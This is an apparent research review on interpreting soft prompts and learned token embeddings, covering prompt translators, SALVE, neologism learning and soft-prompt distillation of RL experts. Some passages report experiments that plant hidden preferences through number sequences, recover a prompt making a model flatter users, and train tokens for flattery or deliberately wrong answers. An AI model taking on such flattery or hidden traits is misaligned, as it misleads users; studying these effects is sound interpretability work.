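InSPEcT scored 0 for both recall and F1 on the classification data. For the instruments prompt, it produced "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", which is almost word for word one of the example tasks that Ramati and colleagues wrote for their target prompts. When the copied vectors convey too little information, the model apparently repeats the examples.

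The choice of layers may explain part of this failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 possible source layers and 32 possible target layers, and most of the 1,024 pairs produce nonsense. Trying them all takes about 25 minutes per dataset on one A100 processor, or about 95 days for the whole classification collection. Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore searched on a small sample and used the best pair, layers 27 and 0, for every dataset. Ramati and colleagues' samples come from many pairs, so a single pair may work poorly for most prompts. Each soft prompt was also trained on only 400 sentences, compared with 50,000 for the original AGNews prompts.

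With a separate search for each of the five original datasets, InSPEcT did much better:

| Dataset | Recall, InSPEcT | Recall, translator | F1, InSPEcT | F1, translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| SST-5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| AGNews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Subj | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| SST-2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A more basic problem is that the search finds the best pair of layers by comparing the outputs with the correct labels. Someone who has found an unlabelled soft prompt would have to choose among 1,024 descriptions without those labels. A trained translator avoids this problem, but it works only for the model it was trained on.

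Kongsomjit and colleagues also dispute the link between a prompt's accuracy and the quality of its description. A prompt for telling apart "pity, empathy, compassion, mercy, sorrow" was only 41% accurate, yet the translator named all five labels and nothing else. Another prompt, for "gps, lidar, braille, sonar, radar", was 93% accurate, but the translator found only "braille" and "sonar". They suggest that a weak prompt may contain the right instructions but the model may fail to carry them out.

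The two findings are compatible. Ramati and colleagues compared prompts for the same task, where low accuracy usually means that the prompt has not learned much yet. Kongsomjit and colleagues compared different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others. A sentence about pity can easily be mistaken for one about compassion, so a prompt can identify the five labels perfectly and still lead to many wrong answers.

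### Using a description as a prompt

Ramati and colleagues also tested a few accurate descriptions by giving them to the model as hard prompts:

| Task | Description used as the prompt | Accuracy with soft prompt | Accuracy with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | A list of five news topics, four of them correct | 0.95 | 0.084 |
| SST-2 | An instruction to identify sentiment | 0.90 | 0.75 |
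| Subj | A definition of "subjective" | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Random guessing among four news topics would score about 0.25, so the score of 0.084 suggests that the model often didn't answer with a valid label. A list of topics doesn't include an instruction to choose one. Ramati and colleagues say they intend their descriptions to inform people, not to replace the soft prompt.

Kongsomjit and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale, with the 96 held-out tasks. They had the translator write ten descriptions for each soft prompt, kept the one that worked best on the task's training examples, and measured how closely the model's outputs matched the correct ones. The measure was ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1:

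| Prompt | ROUGE-L of the outputs |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.70 |
| Translator, best of ten descriptions | 0.22 |
| Translator, one description | 0.18 |
| InSPEcT | about 0.09 |
| Correct written instruction | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase of the correct instruction | 0.27 |

The last two scores come from the training tasks, so the comparison with them is approximate. The translator's descriptions are clearly related to the tasks. They matched or beat a generic prompt with no information about the task in about 84% of cases, compared with about 47% for InSPEcT.

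Kongsomjit and colleagues stress that the descriptions keep about 32% of the soft prompt's performance (0.22 against 0.70), but even the correct instructions score only about 0.24. If a perfect description would score no higher, a perfect translator would still leave a gap of about 0.46. Most of the soft prompt's advantage may therefore come from something in it that no ordinary task description conveys.

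Part of that is probably due to the form of the answer. Suppose the correct output is the single word "plausible", and the model writes, "The answer is plausible because rain makes the ground wet." This is right, but only one of its ten words matches, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.18. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of one-word answers would lead the model to write just the one word. The soft prompt may also encode which answers are most common, or how annotators decided borderline cases.

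The model's ability to follow instructions also affects the scores. When Kongsomjit and colleagues gave the same texts to GPT-4o mini, the fluent prompts all scored higher than they had with Llama. Some of the gap therefore reflects how Llama responds to written prompts rather than what the descriptions leave out. Limiting the model to the permitted answers and comparing its choices could reduce both effects, but neither paper reports such a test for its descriptions.

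### When the behaviour began as text

The gap should be smaller when some written text is known to produce the behaviour. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied such a case in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. In the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, they instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal, and they had it continue 10,000 sequences of numbers. The numbers contain no reference to the animal, but the prompt slightly changes which numbers the model chooses.

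Their method, SALVE, first trains a 128-vector soft prompt to make the same model predict those numbers. It then replaces the system prompt with the soft prompt and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often answers with something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 64 possible next sentences, tests each resulting text as a real system prompt, and keeps the four texts that predict the numbers best.

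Of the 20 descriptions SALVE produced, 18 named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The average prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.523 with no system prompt, 0.410 with the original one and 0.437 with SALVE's descriptions, so the descriptions recovered about three-quarters of the original prompt's effect on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the model named the right one 88% of the time with SALVE's descriptions, compared with 4% without a system prompt and 98% with the original.

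A description can therefore reproduce most of a behaviour that originally came from a description. This supports the view that soft prompts trained on ordinary tasks contain something that their task descriptions leave out. The comparison is not exact, because SALVE tests its sentences against the data and can correct bad ones, whereas the translator can only pick from ten finished descriptions. But the data alone were not enough to identify the animal, since seven other search methods, which never had the model put a soft prompt into words, did not name it in any run.

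A recovered prompt can pass a test as a whole even if some of its sentences are false. In a separate experiment, Hu, Koyejo and Potts recovered a prompt from data chosen to make a model flatter its users. The prompt correctly included an instruction to give only compliments, but it also mentioned being judgmental about carbs. The search can keep a sentence like that if it does little harm to the predictions, and a reader could not tell it from the true ones.

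### Naming the task and explaining the solution

In one task, the model had to fill in a blank by choosing between two options and answering "A" or "B". The translator trained on written instructions produced the description "Identify the correct answer from the given options using the provided context", along with a statement that the answer should be "A" or "B". This description is essentially right, but it doesn't mention the blank.

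The description decoded for SST-5 was completely wrong. It said the task was to sort sentences into invitations to join a group, requests to share a tweet, and other information, when the real task is to grade film reviews. The description was fluent and specific, so a reader who didn't know the task would have no reason to doubt it.

Other descriptions had the right labels but the wrong subject. Subj consists of sentences about films, but the translator described the task as classifying Amazon reviews of food as "subjective" or "objective". It added that a review is objective if a yes/no question can answer it, which makes no sense. It also described a task about whether one event could cause another as a task about holes in a plot. The translator seems to have recovered the permitted answers from the soft prompt and made up the subject.

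Even an accurate description of this kind only states what the task is. For a dataset of essays written by people and AI systems, the translator correctly wrote that the model should label each text "Human" or "Machine". It did not mention which features of the text the soft prompt makes the model use, such as spelling mistakes or long words. A developer usually knows the task already, and would learn more from a description of those features.

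The translator could not have learned to describe how a soft prompt works, because its training descriptions came from the task's instructions, not from an examination of the prompt. If one prompt for film reviews made the model rely on the whole review and another made it rely on the word "not", the translator would have learned to give both the same description. Its training therefore rewards it for recognising which dataset a prompt came from, even when the prompt does something other than what the instructions describe.

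Kongsomjit and colleagues propose to fix this with tasks composed of known steps, such as counting the negative words in a review, so that the correct description would list the steps. That would work only if the soft prompt made the model solve the task through those steps. A stricter test would plant a shortcut in the training data, for example by adding a meaningless word to every positive review. After confirming that the resulting soft prompt makes the model rely on that word, one could check whether the translator's description includes it.

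## Asking a model to explain a word it has learned

Kongsomjit and colleagues had to train a second model to describe soft prompts. If a trained vector could be used in a sentence like an ordinary word, a developer could instead ask the frozen model what the word means. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed teaching models such new words, called neologisms, because people and models may have concepts that no existing word expresses. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can explain a word it has learned this way. The paper calls such an explanation a self-verbalization.

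### Training one new embedding

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only the token's embedding. Every training example is a question followed by a sentence such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. The model receives the token's embedding, not its spelling. The embedding is in effect a one-vector soft prompt, placed inside a sentence instead of in front of the input.

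They trained one word for each of seven behaviours, such as giving short answers or flattering the user. For each behaviour, a stronger model wrote three answers to each of 700 questions, following an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". Each of these answers was paired with a rejected one that showed Gemma's default behaviour. The training loss, called APO-up, is

loss = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)) − log σ(βΔ₊)

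Δ₊ is how far the new word raises the log-probability of the wanted answer above its value in the original model, and Δ₋ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards making the wanted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It could fall even if both answers became less likely, so the second term rewards raising the probability of the wanted answer itself.

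Hewitt and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the word closes:

(score with the word − score without it) / (score of the training answers − score without it)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 787 words and the short training answers averaged 90, so a learned word that lowered the average to about 439 would close half the gap. The seven learned words closed 92% of the gap on average. Only the word for long answers did badly, at 36%. The method also worked for most of five narrower concepts, such as references to islands.

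### Putting the explanation in place of the word

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, a description of the answers it stands for, the tone of those answers, and an instruction that would produce them. They asked each question in three versions. They wrote the beginning of Gemma's reply, for example "Ok, ~short responses are characterized by", so that the model would continue with an explanation. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the twelve replies into one instruction.

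They then replaced the new word with a synonym or the condensed instruction and measured the behaviour again, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed:

| Behaviour | New word | Condensed instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | "identical", 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
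| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "single", 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unparalleled", 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | "tiny", 24% |

The condensed instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words themselves. They worked much better as prompts than the descriptions in the previous section, but these behaviours are simpler and all originally came from a short written instruction.

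The 83% also overstates how well Gemma explained its words, because Gemini could see the behaviour in Gemma's replies. Gemma wrongly explained the word for using "like" as a focus on individual elements, but its replies were full of "like", and Gemini's instruction then recommended "like" as a filler word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked this up from how the replies were written. The same could have happened with flattery, since Gemma complimented the user while listing synonyms.

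The 127% for wrong answers shows a weakness in the test. The training answers came from a model that had been told to be factually wrong or otherwise incorrect, while Gemini's instruction was for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters. This different behaviour still got a high score because a random word is a very wrong answer. Comparing the answers themselves, and not just one score, would have exposed the difference.

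### "Lack" and other odd synonyms

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. Gemma's output included the synonym "lack" and an invented etymology, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". The prompt "Give me a lack answer" still cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same prompt cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

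Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people find unrelated but that has a similar effect on models. Adding "Give me a record answer" to the question left the answer's length unchanged, so the effect doesn't come simply from adding a sentence. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the work, adds that asking for a "single-sentence" answer does not produce the terse tone that "lack" does. I would not call the synonym entirely alien, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out.

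Many of the other odd synonyms may be left over from the start of training. The embeddings for using "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers started as copies of the embedding of "single". For the "like" word, Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". For flattery it listed "unique" and "individual", along with "unmatched" and "unrivaled", which are close to "single" but also flattering. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so a leftover word can partly pass the plug-in test.

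Training can move a word further from its starting point. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method with Mistral 7B, starting both new words from "general". The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the model's synonyms for it included "brief" and "succinct". The word for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%, with synonyms such as "childlike" and "simple". But when the model described child-friendly answers, it sometimes used words that don't exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were attempts at the new word itself, which the model had hardly ever been trained to write.

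### Soft prompts trained inside sentences

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* and the shorter *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, both published by K. Maher in April 2026, apply the same idea to soft prompts of several vectors. They are one person's project reports and use a small model and few examples, but they directly compare the two ways of training.

Maher trained four-vector prompts to make Gemma 3 4B imitate its own behaviour under a known instruction. In the usual set-up, the prompt came before the user's message. In the second set-up, which Maher calls contextualization, the prompt filled the blank in a template chosen at random at each training step from "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___.", "You should ___." and the blank alone. Maher then asked the model what the instruction meant.

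| Target | Gap closed, in front | Gap closed, in sentences | Description, in front | Description, in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | 97% | 99% | "Rewrite." | "Be concise." |
| Answering in Spanish | not reported | not reported | An unfinished sentence in Spanish | "Please respond in Spanish." |
| A dramatic literary persona | 76% | 66% | "Re-write." | "Emulate J.G. Ballard." |

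The gap here is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the target behaviour. The descriptions in the table are samples. One other description of the usual "concise" prompt mentioned being concise, but the rest did not. Putting the Spanish prompt in front of the message made the model write its description in Spanish, so the prompt controlled the explanation instead of being its subject. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* reports that the sentence method also worked for a prompt that produces wrong answers.

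Maher produced the persona by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which made the model write like the narrator of a novel. Because no written instruction produced the persona, there is no correct text to compare the descriptions with. "Emulate J.G. Ballard" is at least a usable instruction, but another description, "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", names a character who does not exist. Maher did not report prompting the model with the descriptions to test whether they produce the same style.

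Maher also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a small number of features, many of which people can label. The written instruction "Be concise" activated 532 features in a middle layer. The usual soft prompt shared 5 of them, and the contextualized one shared 36, including features for brevity. For Spanish, the instruction activated 210 features, of which the usual prompt shared 10 and the contextualized one 27. These results suggest that the model processes contextualized prompts more like text, although they still lack most of the instruction's features.

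For the persona, the overlap rose from 21 to 73 of 3,579 features. Much of this increase may reflect the larger number of active features, since the usual prompt had only 21, all of them shared, while the contextualized one had 92.

### Does a vector have to behave like a word?

A soft prompt that always comes first in the input only has to work in that position. Its training does not require the model to be able to refer to it, negate it or answer questions about it. A vector that takes the place of an adjective has to work through the model's existing processing of adjectives. If it appears in many different sentences, it also cannot depend on the details of any one sentence.

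Several experiments support this account. Hewitt and colleagues first trained each word in only one sentence, "Give me a ~concept answer". For five of the behaviours, the words closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, 75% across several wordings, and 52% when a request combined two words. After training with ten wordings and six negated ones, the result across several wordings rose to 96% and the result for combined words rose to 76%. The new training generally also had ten times as many steps, so the added variety may not explain all of the improvement.

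Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, separated these factors better. They taught a small frozen model new operations on digits, such as turning even digits into 1 and odd digits into 0. They represented each operation with 20 vectors, which replaced its name in the input. They then tested each new operation together with a familiar one that had never accompanied it in training. With the same total number of training examples, accuracy for the even-odd operation was 36% if the examples used it alone, 60% if they combined up to two operations, and 85% if they combined up to three. Placing 20 vectors in front of the input instead worked less well on unfamiliar combinations. They did not ask the model what its new words meant, so the results don't show whether it could explain them.

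*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new embedding on definitions of a concept, without examples of the behaviour. With the embedding for "hallucinations", the model invented more facts when the prompt asserted the concept and fewer when the prompt negated it. An embedding that simply triggered the behaviour would probably not respond to "not" in this way.

The evidence on explanation is more mixed. Maher suggests that models can explain neologisms because the training includes sentences like "What does [neologism] mean?", but Hewitt and colleagues used such questions only after training. In their main experiment, they trained each word in a single sentence, and Gemma could still explain some of the words, so varied sentences are not strictly necessary. Because Maher's comparison changed both the position of the prompt and the number of sentences, it cannot separate their effects.

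A soft prompt may not need a sentence around it either. In SALVE, the method of Hu and colleagues, it has none, yet most of the descriptions were right. The vectors stay in the same position during training and questioning, and instructions normally appear in that position. By contrast, the prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* were trained to detect objects in pictures, and attempts to have the model explain them in that setting failed because it kept predicting detections. Giving the vectors a familiar role seems to help more consistently than varying the sentences around them, but no experiment has tested the two separately. According to Hewitt's summary, the conditions for self-verbalization are not yet known.

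### When a word works but its explanation does not

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained new words with much more varied questions. The model had to name a trait, say whether an answer showed it, choose which of two answers showed more of it, and pick the change that would remove it. With two small models and three concepts, words trained this way almost always passed tests of recognition and consistency. Words trained only through "Give me a ~concept answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. The tests resembled the varied questions, which gave the words trained on those questions an advantage, but the failures show that a word can be trained to change answers without becoming a usable name.

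Three larger models learned a new word for reckless sports advice and answered the recognition and comparison questions about it with at least 93% accuracy. Africa and Holmes then asked each model for the word's meaning or a synonym, 90 times in all. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", although it sometimes said "risky" or "careless". Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo answered "entity" and "object", which are near-synonyms of "thing", the word whose embedding the new one had started from. So even varied training does not guarantee a faithful explanation, and OLMo's answers support the suspicion that some of the odd synonyms in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment were also left over from the starting embedding.

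One reason for such failures is that recognising something and explaining it are different abilities. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this argument about systems that put a model's internal states into words. A description of someone's shirt may be enough to find them in a crowd, but you can't learn from it what they are doing. Similarly, a description may be enough to identify the right internal state without explaining what that state does. The paper also argues that models learn the vocabulary for describing themselves in training rather than reading it off their internal states, so a fluent explanation may not have come from the vector at all.

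Repeating the procedure without the soft prompt can show how much the soft prompt contributed. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports this comparison for object detection. With the soft prompt active, the model wrote descriptions of the objects to be found, which the researchers condensed into a written prompt. That prompt scored 12.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. A prompt produced the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the description's value came from what the model could write anyway.

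Conversely, a correct explanation may fail the plug-in test. Berthon and colleagues gave several ordinary models three examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" raised accuracy substantially more than adding a correct description of the operation. The models had evidently learned to use the word better than its definition, and a trained word could likewise work better than an accurate description of it.

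## Distilling reinforcement-learned experts into soft prompts

The learned words in the previous section stood for behaviours that are easy to name, such as giving short answers, but the behaviours that reinforcement learning (RL) produces are harder to name. In RL, the model writes several answers to a question, a program called a verifier checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that passed. The model's new reasoning habits come from this trial and error rather than from written instructions.

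*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* tested whether a soft prompt can give those habits to the model as it was before RL. The researchers, who call their method CSPD, also examined one prompt in detail and concluded that it contains no message that could be put into words.

### Experts in weights and experts in prompts

Developers often train separate RL experts for mathematics, coding and other domains, all from the same starting model, and then combine them. They can merge the experts by adding up their weight changes, but the changes may interfere with each other. They can also use multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which a student model writes an answer, the expert for that domain computes probabilities for each next token, and gradient descent updates the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the expert's. With either method, developers have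 to combine the experts again whenever they add a new one.

Changing the weights can also damage other abilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, 2026) distilled one or several teachers into Qwen3-8B. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics tests close to the training problems, but scored 2% to 16% below the model they started from on harder tests. Some of the loss remained even when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which generally did better than the student on the harder tests.

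CSPD leaves the weights alone and stores each expert in its own soft prompt:

1. The expert answers questions from its domain.
2. The verifier removes the wrong answers.
3. Gradient descent trains 256 vectors, placed in the system message, to make the frozen pre-RL model give the remaining answers a high probability.

This is ordinary prompt tuning on the expert's answers, except that the researchers divide the loss for each answer by the answer's length so that long answers do not dominate training.

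### How much of the expert's gain a prompt recovers

The researchers measured success by recovery, the share of the expert's improvement that the prompt reproduces. This is similar to the share of the gap closed in the previous section. They tested 23 settings with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. The prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain in 22 of them, and in 15 the prompted model matched or beat the expert. In the examples below, the software task is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs to fix, and the terminal task is Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which the model works by typing commands.

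| Task | Starting model | Without prompt | With prompt | Expert | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B | 76.53 | 89.67 | 90.21 | 96% |
| Mathematics | OLMo-3-7B | 42.97 | 60.13 | 60.72 | 97% |
| Code | Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 55.73 | 69.56 | 69.39 | 101% |
| Code | MiMo-7B | 50.17 | 52.55 | 52.87 | 88% |
| Software | Qwen3-32B | 24.90 | 45.65 | 44.05 | 108% |
| Terminal | Qwen3.6-27B | 43.45 | 48.69 | 46.07 | 200% |

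The percentages above 100 deserve some suspicion. On the terminal task, the expert gained only seven successes in 267 attempts, and the prompt added another seven, so the 200% could easily be luck. The researchers also saved several versions of each prompt during training and reported the one that did best on the test itself. In one mathematics run, recovery peaked at 93% and ended at 86%, so this choice can add several points. In one of the software settings, the prompted model also received the expert's predictions of where the bugs were. But these effects are far too small to explain the large gains, such as Qwen3-32B's 21 points on software bugs.

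Short prompts also recovered much of the gain. With GPT-OSS on mathematics, two vectors recovered 51%, eight recovered 74%, 32 recovered 90% and 256 recovered 93%, but recovery dropped to 88% with 512. Removing wrong answers from the training data helped but was not essential. When only 69% of the answers were correct, the prompt still recovered 90.5% of the gain, compared with 96.1% when all were correct.

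A LoRA adapter with 814,080 trained parameters did about as well as the soft prompt, which had 737,280. The adapter recovered 95.7% of the gain. In the clinical experiments of He and colleagues, by contrast, soft prompts fell far behind LoRA. One likely reason for the difference is that the expert here was trained from the same model, so the model has to change its behavior only modestly to write similar answers.

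RL may also add little information for a soft prompt to store. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RL to train just 13 numbers that adjust the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics and note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

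### Placing four experts side by side

The researchers started with four experts, in mathematics, code, science and instruction following, that other researchers had trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model. They trained a prompt for each expert without data from the other domains, then combined the experts by concatenating their prompts.

A prompt trained alone might stop working when another prompt comes before it, so the researchers put 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt in half of the training examples. This raised the average score of the combined prompts from 64.50 to 66.60, and a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into training steps) raised it to 67.72. Berthon and colleagues had similarly found that their learned words combined better after training in varied combinations.

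| Method | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.94 | 58.61 | 44.38 | 42.71 | 50.41 |
| Each expert on its own domain | 81.77 | 66.92 | 50.44 | 67.33 | 66.61 |
| Each prompt on its own domain | 80.89 | 64.67 | 49.24 | 66.71 | 65.38 |
| Four prompts together | 80.47 | 64.67 | 57.77 | 68.42 | 67.83 |
| MOPD | 83.28 | 66.24 | 55.21 | 66.42 | 67.79 |
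| Merged expert weights | 81.25 | 65.42 | 57.07 | 66.12 | 67.47 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.41 | 64.00 | 56.66 | 62.67 | 66.19 |

The four prompts together performed about as well as MOPD, with a negligible difference of 0.04. MOPD was better at mathematics and code, and the prompts were better at science and following instructions. Reversing the order of the prompts barely changed their average, to 67.72. These results all come from one starting model, and the researchers chose the optimiser and learning rate using the instruction-following test, which may slightly favour their method on that test.

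The average score rose with each added prompt, from 50.41 to 60.99, 61.67, 63.67 and 67.83, but the prompts interfered with each other. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.71 to 64.58, and adding the mathematics prompt then raised it to 68.42. Removing the mathematics prompt from the full set improved the code score by 1.87 points.

Training each new prompt with the earlier ones already in place, so that it could adapt to them, worked worse, with a final average of 65.17. The instruction-following score fell to 50.88 along the way, even though the instruction-following prompt had not changed. A new prompt can evidently disrupt an older one without altering it, perhaps by drawing attention away from it.

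### Facts and reasoning outside the training domains

The researchers also tried the combined prompts on six tests outside the four domains:

| Test | What it measures | Starting model | MOPD | Merged weights | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Refusing only unsafe requests | 80.4 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 64.6 | 61.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| BFCL | Using software tools | 47.6 | 49.4 | 48.5 | 55.6 |
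| TriviaQA | Recalling facts from memory | 31.5 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| BBEH | Difficult reasoning | 11.1 | 23.9 | 25.6 | 25.8 |
| FinQA | Reasoning about financial data | 66.3 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 72.5 |

The prompts had the highest average, at 56.6 compared with 54.1 for merged weights and 53.5 for MOPD. The score on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, rose by only two points, while the score on BBEH, which tests reasoning, more than doubled. This suggests that the prompts mostly contain ways of working through a problem, which help on unfamiliar puzzles but cannot supply a missing fact.

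Nobody trained these prompts on trivia, so the contrast between TriviaQA and BBEH doesn't test whether a soft prompt can store facts. Merged weights show the same pattern, scoring 33.6 on TriviaQA and 25.6 on BBEH, so it probably reflects what the experts learned in RL rather than a limit of soft prompts. Some of the improvement on BBEH may also come from finishing answers or giving them in the required form, because the starting score of 11.1 is very low.

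The science results give stronger evidence that the prompts carry habits more than facts. The test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Gupta and colleagues also used. The science prompt alone raised the score by about five points, and all four prompts together raised it by 13. Removing the mathematics prompt from the full set lowered the score by 6.5 points. With the prompts in reverse order, removing the science prompt lowered it by only 1.5. If the gain had come mainly from scientific facts, the science prompt should have mattered most.

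### Serving many experts at once

Merging a LoRA adapter into the model's weights avoids slowing the model down, but this doesn't work when a service processes requests for many different adapters in one batch. The service then has to apply each adapter separately, in every adapted layer, for every token the model writes. According to *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026), this is slow because the model's writing speed depends on how fast the processor can load data from memory, and each adapter is more data to load.

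The model processes a soft prompt only once, before it starts to write. After that, each new token attends to a few more stored keys and values. The CSPD researchers compared the speed of soft prompts and LoRA using GPT-OSS-20B on one processor, which handled 32 requests at a time, each with a different soft prompt or LoRA adapter. The model produced 721 tokens per second with neither, 715 with soft prompts and 299 with rank-4 LoRA adapters. The slowest 5% of requests waited at least 17 seconds for their first token with soft prompts and at least 39 seconds with LoRA.

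Lanpouthakoun and colleagues got a similar speed-up with a different method, applying LoRA only while the model processed the input. With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, this produced almost 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA. The similar results suggest that the repeated work during generation is the main cause of the slowdown.

The inputs in the CSPD test were 20,480 tokens long, so a soft prompt of 256 vectors made them only 1.25% longer. The same prompt would double the length of a 256-token question, and four such prompts would add 1,024 positions. The advantage over LoRA also disappears if all users need the same adapter.

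### Measuring how close the prompted model is to the expert

Test scores show that a prompt works but not what it changes. The CSPD researchers therefore compared the models' predictions token by token, using the KL divergence, which the *Cartridges* researchers had used as a training loss. For an expert T and another model A, it is

D(T‖A) = Σ T(w) × log( T(w) / A(w) )

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and T(w) and A(w) are the probabilities that the two models give it. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. It grows most when A gives a low probability to a token that the expert considers likely.

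Suppose that, after a calculation, the expert gives "But" and "So" a probability of 0.5 each, while the model without a prompt gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. If a prompt changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence drops to about 0.02, so the prompt has closed 96% of the gap. But the probability of "But" has moved from 0.1 to 0.4, which is three-quarters of the way to the expert's 0.5. When two predictions are already close, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between them, so the share of the gap closed is larger than the share of the distance the probabilities have moved.

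The researchers studied the 256-vector mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B on 100 questions kept out of training, 60 from AIME and 40 from MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. The expert, the model without the prompt and the model with it each answered every question twice. The researchers then ran all three models on the same answers and compared their predictions at every position.

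On the expert's answers, the prompt reduced the average divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. By the square rule, this moved the probabilities very roughly two-thirds of the way to the expert's. The prompt closed 2% of the gap with its vectors at their random starting values, and 78% after 40 training steps. It closed almost as much, 86.5%, on answers that the other two models had written.

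The researchers then looked at the 2,000 positions where the prompt most increased the probability of the answer's next token, and the 2,000 where it most decreased it. The tokens made more likely were most often a question mark, "But" and "Check", while those made less likely were most often paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus". The model tends to state a result and move on without the prompt, but with it more often stops to question the result, as the expert does.

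From this, the researchers conclude that the prompt works mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. The word lists support checking as one effect, but "mainly" is a guess, because the lists come from the most extreme positions and the researchers did not calculate how much of the 86.8% comes from checking.

### Vectors that move far and keep their nearest word

Finding the nearest word to each prompt vector would not have revealed any of this. After training, 84% to 100% of the vectors in the prompts for six models were still nearest to their starting token. Yet in five of those models the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34, an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

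This is possible because the vector can move along an extra dimension. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "good" at (1, 0, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1, 0), and a prompt vector starts at "good". If training moves it to (1, 0, 3), it is farther from both words, which are zero in the third dimension. Its cosine with "good" falls from 1 to 0.32, but its cosine with "bad" is still 0, so "good" remains the nearest word.

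Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so there are many such directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, and their cosine is usually within 0.03 of zero. Even the closest of 150,000 random directions to a given one would have a cosine of only about 0.07. Real embeddings are not random, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why the starting word can remain the closest match with a cosine of 0.3.

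Khashabi and colleagues had to train their prompts to stay close to misleading text to demonstrate waywardness. Here, the words nearest to each vector were uninformative even after ordinary training, because they mostly reflect where the vector started.

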